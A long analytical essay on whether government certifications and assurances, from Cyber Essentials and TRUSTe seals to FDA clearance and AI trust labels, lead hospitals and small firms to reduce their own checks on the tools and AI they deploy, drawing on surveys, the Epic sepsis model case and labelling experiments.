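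Insurers are a less direct test, because states regulate them and Dodd-Frank did not bind state regulators. From 2009 those regulators replaced ratings with loss estimates from two asset managers, PIMCO and BlackRock, when setting capital requirements for mortgage securities, so insurers still had an outsider's judgement to rely on. The change also lowered the capital that insurers had to hold. *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) found that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets.

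This evidence fits the rival explanation fairly well. Many investors would have relied on ratings even if no rule had rewarded them for it, because analysing thousands of bonds is expensive and ratings are often informative. But contracts and holdings are only indirect signs of how much analysis investors do, and a bank could keep using ratings while also hiring more analysts. The rules clearly raised the value of a good rating, but the evidence that they reduced investors' own checks is much weaker. A six-person clinic has no analysts to test its chatbot, so it would be even less likely than a bank to start its own checks just because a certificate had lost its official status.

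## Security and privacy certificates among small firms

A certificate seems to affect a small firm's own checks differently depending on whether the firm or its supplier holds it. Britain's basic cybersecurity certificate appears to make the firms that earn it more careful with their own systems, although most of the evidence is self-reported. Many of the same firms spend less time checking a supplier that has the certificate. A small firm that deploys AI is usually in the buyer's position.

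### Five controls and two levels

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014 to protect organisations of any size against common attacks from the internet. To pass, a firm must have firewalls, set up its computers securely, limit who can use which accounts, block malicious software and install security updates promptly. For the basic certificate, the firm fills in an online questionnaire, someone at board level signs it off, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year.

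The *Cyber Essentials brochure* from the government's National Cyber Security Centre explains that the scheme's designers had in mind an attacker on the internet using publicly known tools. They turned down many suggested extra controls, partly because each would have made the certificate harder and more expensive to get. A certified firm may therefore still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker who targets it specifically. The scheme's scope is public, though, unlike that of the American federal test of AI models.

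Within that scope, the controls seem to work. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the consultancy Pye Tait carried out for Britain's technology department, DSIT, cites research by Such and colleagues on 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully dealt with 69% of the 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one of these firms, and partly dealt with another 29%. A certified firm therefore has good reason to feel somewhat safer, and could drop a few other precautions without being complacent.

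### Whether certified firms relaxed

In late 2023 Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held the certificate or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never had it. The answers don't suggest that the certificate led firms to do less about security. Although 91% of current and former holders said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected against a common attack, they rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among firms that had never certified. Most (76%) said they had taken steps beyond the five controls, and 71% said the scheme had made their organisation take security more seriously.

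Interviews suggest this may be because firms that discover weaknesses while certifying have a reason to look for more. About half of the 33 users whom Pye Tait interviewed said that certifying had exposed weaknesses they hadn't known about. At one firm with fewer than ten staff, a mechanical engineer had set up the security and thought it was going quite well until a local specialist found "interesting holes".

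The survey can't establish that this is typical. Pye Tait reached the certified firms mostly through the companies that had assessed them, and only 6% of the uncertified firms it telephoned took part. The uncertified firms were also more likely to call themselves "very confident" that they were protected. Pye Tait attributed this to overconfidence, which may be right, but the survey method may also have contributed. Nearly all the uncertified firms spoke to an interviewer, while the certified firms filled in a form online, and people may present themselves more favourably to an interviewer.

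The 76% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. One organisation gave as its example of a further step a procedure for installing updates within 14 days, which it described as one of the scheme's requirements. The published results cover what firms added but not what they stopped doing, and DSIT discusses complacency only as a possible problem among uncertified firms. Pye Tait did not survey the same firms before and after they certified, so the certified firms may have been more worried to begin with.

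Many firms got certified for reasons other than security. The main reason was a contract for 35% and a customer's demand for another 17%. Only 16% mainly wanted better security, and the share was 9% among firms with fewer than ten staff. For about half of holders, the certificate therefore served mainly as a regulatory licence or its commercial equivalent, and two interviewees called it a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. Most holders still reported doing more than they had to, which is mildly encouraging.

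The government's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) has better sampling, with a random sample of 2,112 businesses. Of these, 5% held Cyber Essentials, while 24% reported having controls in all five areas, so most firms with the controls had no certificate. Those uncertified firms would make a useful comparison group, but the survey's chapters on attitudes and security practices don't report whether certified firms became complacent.

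### Fewer insurance claims

Insurance claims have the advantage of not depending on how careful firms think they are. The National Cyber Security Centre reported that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. The figure later rose to 92%. In her October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, UK cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark cited the 92% as proof that the scheme improves security.

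It isn't proof, because firms choose whether to certify. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held the certificate in early 2024, according to the news site The Record, and this small group could easily be unusual. Asked how fully they would have adopted each of the five controls without the scheme, certified firms gave average answers between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. If they were right, they would have had few claims anyway. (They may also have been flattering themselves.)

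Suppose the certificate prevents no claims, and that 1 in 100 careful firms makes a claim each year, compared with 7 in 100 careless firms. If every certified firm is careful and two thirds of uncertified firms are careless, uncertified firms make 5 claims per 100 firms. Certified firms then make 80% fewer claims, even though the certificate has no effect. But this requires careless firms to claim seven times as often as careful ones, and the certificate to separate the two almost perfectly. The controls probably do prevent some claims, and certified firms are unlikely to have relaxed enough to lose the whole benefit, but the claims data can't show how much of it they lost.

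### The TRUSTe seal

Firms that choose to certify can also be worse than average. TRUSTe, an American organisation, issued privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with separate data on website safety. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

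The explanation is *adverse selection*, which here means that the sites with the most to gain from looking safe are the most likely to seek a seal. A dubious site may gain a lot from one, while a famous shop gains little because its customers already trust it. If the issuer doesn't check carefully, dubious sites get seals, and a site with a seal is then more likely to be untrustworthy than one without, though visitors assume the opposite.

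A hypothetical example shows how strict the checks would have to be. Out of 900 honest sites and 100 dubious ones, 90 honest sites and 40 dubious ones apply for a seal. If the issuer accepts everyone, 31% of the sites with a seal are dubious, compared with 7% of the rest. The issuer has to reject 30 of the 40 dubious applicants for a site with a seal to be as safe as one picked at random from all 1,000, and more than 30 for it to be safer.

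When Edelman first published the finding, TRUSTe (2006) rejected it, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had first needed to change its policies, practices or website. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's result. In the example, turning away 12% of applicants removes about 16 sites. Even if all 16 were dubious, 21% of the sites with a seal would still be dubious, two and a half times the share among the other sites. A site can also improve to get a seal and still be worse than average. TRUSTe had a better point about scope, since its standards concerned privacy and Edelman's data concerned safety more broadly, though a visitor who saw the word "trust" on a seal might not have drawn that distinction.

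In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman adds that issuers are unlikely to set tough rules when they are paid for each certificate and earn nothing by refusing one. He found that a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, BBBOnline, did not have the same problem. Cyber Essentials may have a mild version of it, because the companies that assess applicants often advise them as well. Pye Tait's report recommends encouraging assessors to give advice, which is probably good for the applicant's security but less good for a customer who assumes the assessor only tested the applicant.

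Edelman studied websites, not their visitors, so the result doesn't show that anyone took less care after seeing a seal. Visitors who did would have been less careful on the riskier sites. A voluntary AI label could attract riskier vendors in the same way if its issuer seldom refused anyone.

### Random workplace inspections

Comparing inspected workplaces with others is normally misleading, because inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble. Choosing workplaces at random avoids this problem, and California's safety agency did so for some of its inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

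Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (margin of error about 2% to 18%). The cost of injuries fell by 26%, but this estimate is very imprecise (8% to 51%). The researchers found no sign that inspected employers lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study of a federal programme, found that each randomly assigned inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over the next five years. Those figures imply about 27 serious injuries per workplace without an inspection, so these were large or dangerous sites, and an office would have much less to gain.

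This is the best evidence that a government check can make a firm safer overall, even if the firm relaxes some of its own precautions. If passing an inspection had generally made employers complacent, injuries should have risen. Some employers may still have become complacent after an inspector found nothing wrong, which the averages might not show. The averages also don't separate the effect of fixing hazards that inspectors told employers to fix from the effect of any extra care that employers took voluntarily.

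Unlike a reassuring headline, an inspection examines the employer's own machines, identifies what is wrong with them and can lead to penalties. Cyber Essentials certification is gentler, but the firm still has to examine its own computers, fix what fails and repeat the process the following year, whereas its customers do none of this.

### Buying from a certified supplier

Pye Tait also asked certificate holders how they check their suppliers. Of the 60% who spent any time on these checks, 48% said they saved time when a supplier had the basic certificate, and 59% when the supplier had Cyber Essentials Plus. The savings, averaged over firms that check suppliers, were as follows.

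| Size of the firm doing the checking | Time spent on an uncertified supplier | Saved if supplier has basic certificate | Saved if supplier has Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 staff | 216 minutes | 31% | 36% |
| 10 to 49 staff | 234 minutes | 21% | 32% |
| 50 to 249 staff | 324 minutes | 18% | 33% |
| 250 staff or more | 312 minutes | 16% | 25% |

The smallest firms originally spent the least time on checks and cut the largest share of it. They cut about as much for the basic certificate, which rests on the supplier's own answers, as for the other, which rests on an outside test. Medium-sized firms cut nearly twice as much for the tested certificate as for the basic one. These figures are respondents' rough estimates, from between 58 and 84 firms in each group, so the pattern could be partly chance. It is still some of the most direct evidence available that small organisations check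 less when a government-backed assurance covers what they are buying.

Much of the time saving may be justified. A buyer can reasonably skip questions about firewalls and updates if an assessor has already reviewed the answers. Supplier questionnaires also cover matters the certificate doesn't, such as how the supplier stores data and whether it screens its staff, and the firms still spent most of the time on checks that they had spent before. DSIT counts the saved time as a benefit and wants buyers to save more. It is not known whether any firm dropped the wrong questions. When Pye Tait asked holders whether they had seen fewer incidents since using the certificate to manage suppliers, 8% said yes, 35% said no and 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

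Holding a certificate can also lead a firm to demand more of its suppliers. Over half of the users interviewed said the scheme had prompted them to increase security checks on their suppliers. A medium-sized charity said that going through the process had taught it what to expect of anyone handling its data. This is consistent with the time savings, since a firm that has learned which questions matter may ask more of them overall but need to ask fewer when a supplier has already answered them.

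Most small firms have little supplier checking to cut. In DSIT's 2025/2026 survey, only 12% of businesses with fewer than ten staff had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers. When buying software, 38% of all businesses said security wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies. For these firms, a well-known name already provides the reassurance that a government test might offer, so the test would change little unless it led them to take more risks in how they use the software.

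The six-person clinic is a buyer in this sense. The government's test did not give it a list of faults in its own setup or require it to fix anything. Evidence that certified firms and inspected workplaces become more careful is therefore a weak guide to how the clinic will respond, and evidence about supplier checks is a better one. The clinic could get its own Cyber Essentials certificate, and its manager might then ask the vendor harder questions about patient records. But the assessor would review the clinic's firewalls, accounts and updates, and would not check what the chatbot tells patients about their medication.

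## How much hospitals and small firms check the AI they deploy

An assurance can reduce only the checks that a deployer would otherwise have made. Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report testing at least some of it on their own data, so they have checks they could cut. Independent hospitals test far less, and a six-person clinic probably tests even less. An assurance may affect these smaller deployers mainly by encouraging them to adopt AI or use it for riskier work.

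### How many hospitals test their models

The American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey asks about predictive AI, meaning software that estimates things like a patient's risk of falling or missing an appointment. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in Health Affairs in 2025. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias, such as more false alarms for one group of patients than for another.

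Probably fewer than 39% of these hospitals tested nothing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey but separated hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some or a few. In 2023, 63% tested all or most models for accuracy, and another 17% tested some or a few. Nong's 61% is close to the first figure, so it almost certainly leaves out the hospitals that tested only some or a few.

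By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and 82% of those hospitals tested at least some of their models for accuracy. The table shows how much these rates varied. Its last three columns give the share of hospitals using predictive AI that did each check for all or most of their models.

| Hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive AI | Test accuracy | Test for bias | Monitor after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
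| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap between group members and independent hospitals widened in a year. Accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% among group members, while among independents it went from 44% to 41%. Healthcare Dive reports that Nong and colleagues saw signs of a "growing digital divide" between richer and poorer hospitals. Part of the gap may exist because the survey question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a group member could count a test that its headquarters had done.

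These figures are also self-reported, and only about half of hospitals responded. The survey counts a quick comparison of 50 cases the same as a year-long trial. In 2024, 15% of users didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

Three quarters of the hospitals held more than one person or committee accountable for evaluating models. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each provide a line of defence. Shared accountability could work that way in hospitals, but each party could also assume that another has done the checking, as happened among the firms that shared responsibility for the cladding at Grenfell.

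### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of an unchecked hospital model concerns sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection. At least 350,000 American adults with sepsis die in hospital each year, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, and delays in treatment make death more likely. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

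Researchers usually judge such models by the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside tests from 11 sites and found 0.65. In one of the studies, results at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

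In a 2021 test at the University of Michigan, about 66 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44. It also raised false alarms about another 159 patients, so only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well partly by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one.

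The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not cleared Epic's sepsis model. *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations* (2024) found that no commercially available sepsis tool of this kind had FDA clearance, although hospitals used them routinely. The Epic case therefore shows hospitals relying on a vendor and isn't evidence of how they respond to government assurances. Later articles about FDA-cleared AI often cite the case, which makes this distinction easy to miss.

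At least one hospital was still checking, since Michigan's own researchers found the problem. Epic's claims were also sometimes accurate. Its model for predicting when patients will deteriorate scored 0.79 in outside tests, almost exactly the 0.80 that Epic's own figures imply. But a hospital that tested neither model couldn't have known which of Epic's claims was accurate.

Epic released a much better sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's claims. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model. Some may have had good reasons, such as the work involved in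 switching, but published evidence of a fault doesn't prompt every deployer to act.

### Why results differ between hospitals

Even the better model needed different cutoffs at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to flag patients who scored 14 or more, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use a cutoff of 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's cutoff. The share of flagged patients who developed sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%.

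Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model is probably better at spotting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital than sepsis that develops during a stay. It did worse at specialist centres, which treat sicker and more complicated patients. It also can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which some hospitals are slower to produce. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and before a blood count was available, so the model could not give a useful warning.

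No central test could settle these matters for every hospital, because they depend on who its patients are and how fast its laboratory works. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

A hospital checking a model also has to decide whether to count each patient stay or each prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the new model scored 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once. The model updates its predictions throughout a stay, and when the researchers counted every prediction separately, it scored 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital that relied on the first figure could turn on the alerts and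 find that nurses soon ignore them.

### What FDA clearance establishes

FDA clearance is probably the closest thing to a government AI assurance already in wide use by deployers. By December 2025 the agency had authorised 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them for radiology (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Most came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The De Novo route, for new kinds of device, requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on such a comparison.

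*Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*, a guide for heart specialists, explains that FDA clearance confirms that a model can do a defined technical task under specified conditions. The evidence usually comes from past cases, and the FDA reviews one fixed version of the model. Manufacturers don't have to show that patients do better. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death or readmission. The other devices may still work well, and the FDA has some unpublished monitoring data. But a hospital can't tell from the clearance whether a device will help its own patients.

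Clearance can still involve substantial work. Bayesian Health, whose sepsis tool the FDA cleared in 2026, spent years agreeing on definitions of sepsis with the agency and testing the model in varied hospitals, according to MedCity News (2026). It also had to assess the risks of missed cases and of too many alerts, and set up post-launch monitoring. Its chief executive, Suchi Saria, thinks any AI that affects patient care needs far more rigour than most tools now get, though she has a commercial reason to say so. A hospital that learned of this work could reasonably do somewhat less testing of its own.

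Health systems generally rely on the FDA to vet their AI tools, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). The article also quotes Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, as saying that users need to validate AI in the situation where they use it. A model trained on patients in Boston, for example, may not work in Santa Fe.

US law excludes some clinical decision-support software from device regulation, so it needs no clearance. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which tools qualify for this exclusion, removing a discussion of how urgent the clinician's decision is and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concludes that this gives developers more ways to avoid device status, though Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software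 Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift. If more tools reach hospitals without review, hospitals' own checks will matter more.

### Whether hospitals test cleared tools less

Comparing how thoroughly hospitals test cleared and uncleared tools would give the best evidence here on whether government assurance replaces deployers' own checks. Nong's data don't allow this comparison because, as MedTech Dive points out, they don't show how many of the models were medical devices.

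The nearest evidence on cleared tools comes from radiology. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a 2022 survey of 491 hospital leaders, radiologists and other staff. In the survey, 44% said they used AI imaging tools for clinical purposes, and users varied widely in how they assessed and monitored these tools. Some hospitals evidently still check cleared tools, but there was no comparison group using uncleared tools, so it is unknown whether clearance reduces checking on average.

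Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than hospitals that used a model from their records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals may test less when they can rely on a vendor's work, but a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one, so it might test more even if vendors had no such effect.

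The leading vendor's customers, however, were much more likely than other vendors' customers to test for accuracy (80% against 52%). This is the opposite of what one would expect if a trusted name were enough to make hospitals relax their checks. But these customers may have more money and staff, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

Sepsis tools now offer a better opportunity to study this. The FDA authorised its first AI sepsis tool, from Prenosis, in 2024, according to MedTech Dive, and Bayesian's followed two years later. Hospitals also use uncleared tools for much the same job. Researchers could compare how long hospitals test cleared and uncleared tools before switching on the alerts. Better still, they could follow hospitals that already use a tool when its maker obtains clearance, and see whether they then monitor it less.

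### Small firms

Small firms' checks on AI are much less well documented than hospitals'. In the British government's cybersecurity survey, few of the smallest firms had formally reviewed their suppliers, and many businesses of all sizes trusted software because it came from an established company. These answers concern security, so they are only a rough guide to how firms check AI. Testing a chatbot with 20 difficult questions also takes less expertise than reviewing a supplier.

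Independent hospitals are another rough guide to small clinics. Only 41% of those using predictive AI test most of their models for accuracy, even though they have clinical staff, patient data and usually someone in charge of technology. A clinic with six staff has fewer of the resources that testing requires, so small clinics are unlikely to do better, except with tools simple enough to check by reading the output.

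Staff may not check AI output carefully even when their employer requires it. UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) describes a fictional manager who uses an AI tool to score job applications. Her employer requires managers to check the scores before choosing whom to interview. She finds them plausible and changes none, reasoning that her employer wouldn't have provided an unreliable tool. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. But her employer could truthfully say in a survey that staff review AI output, so survey figures may overstate how much checking there is for government assurances to reduce.

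### Adoption without checks

An assurance can't reduce the checks of a deployer that does none, but it can still affect whether that deployer uses AI. The 2024 figures suggest that this matters more for independent hospitals than for those in a group. About 63% of independent hospitals didn't use predictive AI, 22% used it without testing most of their models for accuracy, and 15% used it and tested most of their models. For hospitals in a group, the figures were about 14%, 21% and 65%.

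Suppose an assurance leads a third of the hospitals that test most of their models to stop, and a fifth of the hospitals that don't use AI to adopt it. If the new users test at the same rate as existing users of their type, then among 100 independent hospitals, 5 stop testing and about 7 start using AI without testing most of it. Among 100 hospitals that belong to a group, about 22 stop testing and fewer than 1 starts using AI without testing most of it. The one-third and one-fifth figures are invented, but the difference between the two types of hospital comes mainly from real differences in how many already use and test AI.

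New adoption can be good for patients, since a mediocre sepsis warning may be better than none. But a hospital that doesn't test the tool won't find out whether it is one of the hospitals where the tool barely beats chance.

An assurance could also lead existing users to give AI riskier work. In 2024, about nine in ten hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' risks, but only about 45% used it to recommend treatments. Chang and colleagues suggest that the risk of errors may explain the difference, and that more hospitals may use AI to recommend treatments as they become comfortable with it. If worry about errors holds hospitals back, a reassuring government statement could remove that worry even though their checks stayed the same.

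Generative AI, which produces text and includes chatbots, has spread without much sign of such worry. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The share using tools built into their records system rose from 32% to 61% in a year. Hospitals adopting it this fast may not need a government's encouragement for everyday uses such as writing up notes. More sensitive uses have more room to grow, as 32% of hospitals had a chatbot for patients.

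Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI and less likely to test it. Richwine and colleagues found no clear difference in the use of generative AI after adjusting for other hospital characteristics, so critical access hospitals may be adopting it about as readily as similar hospitals elsewhere.

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of users that tested all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%. An assurance could persuade a hospital that does no testing not to start. A study would miss this effect if it looked only for a fall in testing after a government announcement, so it would need to compare hospitals that heard the announcement with similar ones that didn't.

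## Experiments in which people are told that AI is certified or regulated

Experiments can show how people react to news that an AI tool is certified, which surveys of hospitals can't, because researchers decide at random who hears the news. People who hear that an AI system is certified usually say they trust it more and are more willing to use it. One experiment also measured vigilance, which certification lowered slightly until people had seen how well the system worked. But most participants were members of the public, and many were judging an AI that did not exist. Managers who read about regulation, on the other hand, became more cautious.

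### Vigilance before and after use

The psychologist Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues presented the vigilance experiment in April 2026 at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the work by the consultancy OwnYourAI, 644 people took part online, using an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. The system was certified for some people and uncertified for others, and could be reliable or unreliable in either case.

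Before participants used the system, their trust in it averaged 3.53 if it was certified and 3.19 if it wasn't. Their vigilance averaged 3.67 if it was certified and 3.87 if it wasn't, a smaller difference than the one in trust. Because vigilance was measured before the task, it reflects how watchful people felt, not how many of the system's answers they checked. This is still the most direct evidence so far that an AI certificate can make people less watchful.

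The certificate was apparently unrelated to whether a participant got the reliable system, so the drop in vigilance was unwarranted, although participants couldn't have known that. A real certificate would usually provide some information about reliability, which would justify part of the drop.

After people had used the system, certification no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance. The system's reliability mattered most. An unreliable system also disappointed people more if it was certified, which lowered their trust further. This suggests that people can quickly lose misplaced trust in a certificate, provided they find out when the AI is wrong.

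The fading of the effect in the experiment is a poor guide to how long a clinic would stay relaxed. Participants learned how reliable the system was by doing the task, but a clinic may not find out, particularly if it has cut the checks that would reveal problems. Suppose its chatbot gives one harmful answer in every 200 conversations, and a nurse who read that conversation would spot the problem. If the nurse reads 20 transcripts a week, the chance of finding at least one harmful answer within six months is 93%. If a certificate persuades the manager that five a week is enough, the chance falls to 48%.

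OwnYourAI also reports that certification led people to follow correct advice more often, mainly when the system was unreliable, and interprets this as more appropriate reliance. That may be too generous, because people who follow all advice more often also follow correct advice more often. Suppose an AI is right in 60 cases out of 100, and someone who can't tell its good advice from its bad follows it 70% of the time. This person follows 42 correct answers and 28 wrong ones. If a certificate raises the 70% to 80%, the person follows 48 correct answers and 32 wrong ones.

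Whether the change helps depends on how accurate people are without the AI. Overall accuracy rises from 57% to 58% for someone who would get 50% of cases right alone, but falls from 63% to 62% for someone who would get 70% right alone. The result on correct advice therefore isn't enough to tell whether the certificate made people more discerning or only more deferential. That would also require knowing how often they accepted wrong advice, which OwnYourAI's summary doesn't report.

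### Labels on systems that nobody used

Most other experiments asked people to judge a description of an AI system. An early one, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated both out of 100. They then read about an existing Swiss label for digital services and rated both uses again, this time supposing the AI had earned the label.

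Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by about 8 and 5 points, respectively. When asked directly, 71% said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label.

These increases may be inflated. No comparison group rated the AI twice without seeing a label, so some of the change could have come from simply rating it again. Shortly before the second ratings, the researchers had also asked people whether a label would make them more accepting, and some may have tried to be consistent with their answer.

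The Swiss label also covers less than its wording suggests. Its 35 criteria fall into four categories. One category, "reliability", includes a requirement that the provider take steps to keep the service running, but a clinic's manager could easily think that a reliable chatbot is one that gives correct answers. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people before the survey, and the label's definition of reliability matched what eight of them had in mind. Its definition of "fair user interaction" matched what only two had in mind.

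Some interviewees noticed that the label included no measure of accuracy and worried that it could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. Yet typical trust ratings rose for every use, including medical diagnosis, even though the label certifies very little about that use. Shoppers made the same mistake about what the inspection mark on meat covered.

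de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, dealt with the missing comparison group by randomly deciding who would see a label. They ran three studies, each with fictional AI systems and a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label than without one. "Cognitive trust" means belief in the system's competence, as opposed to a feeling that it is well-intentioned.

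| Participants | Label | Rise in cognitive trust | Rise in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 people recruited through social media and messages, mostly in Germany | Simple | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 232 people recruited the same way | Simple | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| The same 232 people | With seven principles of trustworthy AI | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 846 people resembling the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity | With seven principles of trustworthy AI | 0.79 | 0.64 |

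The last two rows used the same label, but its effect on intention to use was about a quarter as large in the British study, which had the bigger and more representative sample. The British study also told the comparison group that the AI had not received a certificate, which should if anything have widened the gap between the groups. The British figure is therefore the best of these estimates, and the much larger ones from convenience samples are probably too high. Even the British effect is large enough to matter if people act on their intentions.

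De Almeida and colleagues' first two studies asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used AI to assess applicants. Like the clinic's patients, and unlike its manager, applicants have no transcripts to read or checks to drop. People in the Swiss survey also mostly rated AI that would make decisions or recommendations about themselves. The results are therefore better evidence of whether the public accepts AI than of how carefully organisations test it.

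Patients' trust does affect the clinic's safety, though. A patient who doubts what the chatbot says about a bleeding wound may phone a nurse, which protects the patient even if the clinic does no checks of its own. If the clinic put a certification label on its chatbot, some patients might stop phoning. The manager's checks and the patients' caution could then weaken at the same time.

### Stakes and unlabelled systems

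The British study also varied the stakes. Some participants considered AI that screened job or university applications, while others considered AI that recommended music or television series. Participants saw the screening AI as more consequential, but the label raised trust and intention to use by similar amounts for both. The Swiss survey had found a somewhat larger effect when the stakes were high, perhaps partly because trust in the low-stakes uses started higher and had less room to rise.

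De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people assume the certifiers have already taken the higher risk into account. A clinic manager who reasoned this way would find a label as reassuring for medication advice as for opening hours. That would be sensible only if the certifiers had tested the medication advice.

Each person in the British study rated two systems, and the second never had a label. People who had seen a label on the first system gave the second a cognitive trust rating of 3.92, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. So the label made people slightly warier of other products, whereas Viscusi thought safety caps on aspirin had made parents more careless with other medicines.

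The difference may come from what people knew. De Almeida and colleagues told everyone that the second system had no certificate, whereas ordinary painkiller bottles carried no notice that they lacked a safety cap. A clinic may likewise never learn which of its vendor's products the government left untested. The experiment shows that people can distinguish certified products from uncertified ones when someone points out the difference.

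### Who issues the certificate and what it covers

Not every experiment found that labels raise trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally made no difference to trust, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This could partly be because people inclined to trust institutions may also be inclined to trust AI. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people on certified AI for job interviews, similarly found that it mattered how much people trusted the label itself.

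A government announcement may therefore lead one clinic's manager to relax checks but have no effect on another manager who distrusts the government. Averaging across both would make the effect look small. For example, if 30% of clinics halved their checks and the rest changed nothing, average checking would fall by only 15%, although patients at the clinics that cut back would be considerably less protected.

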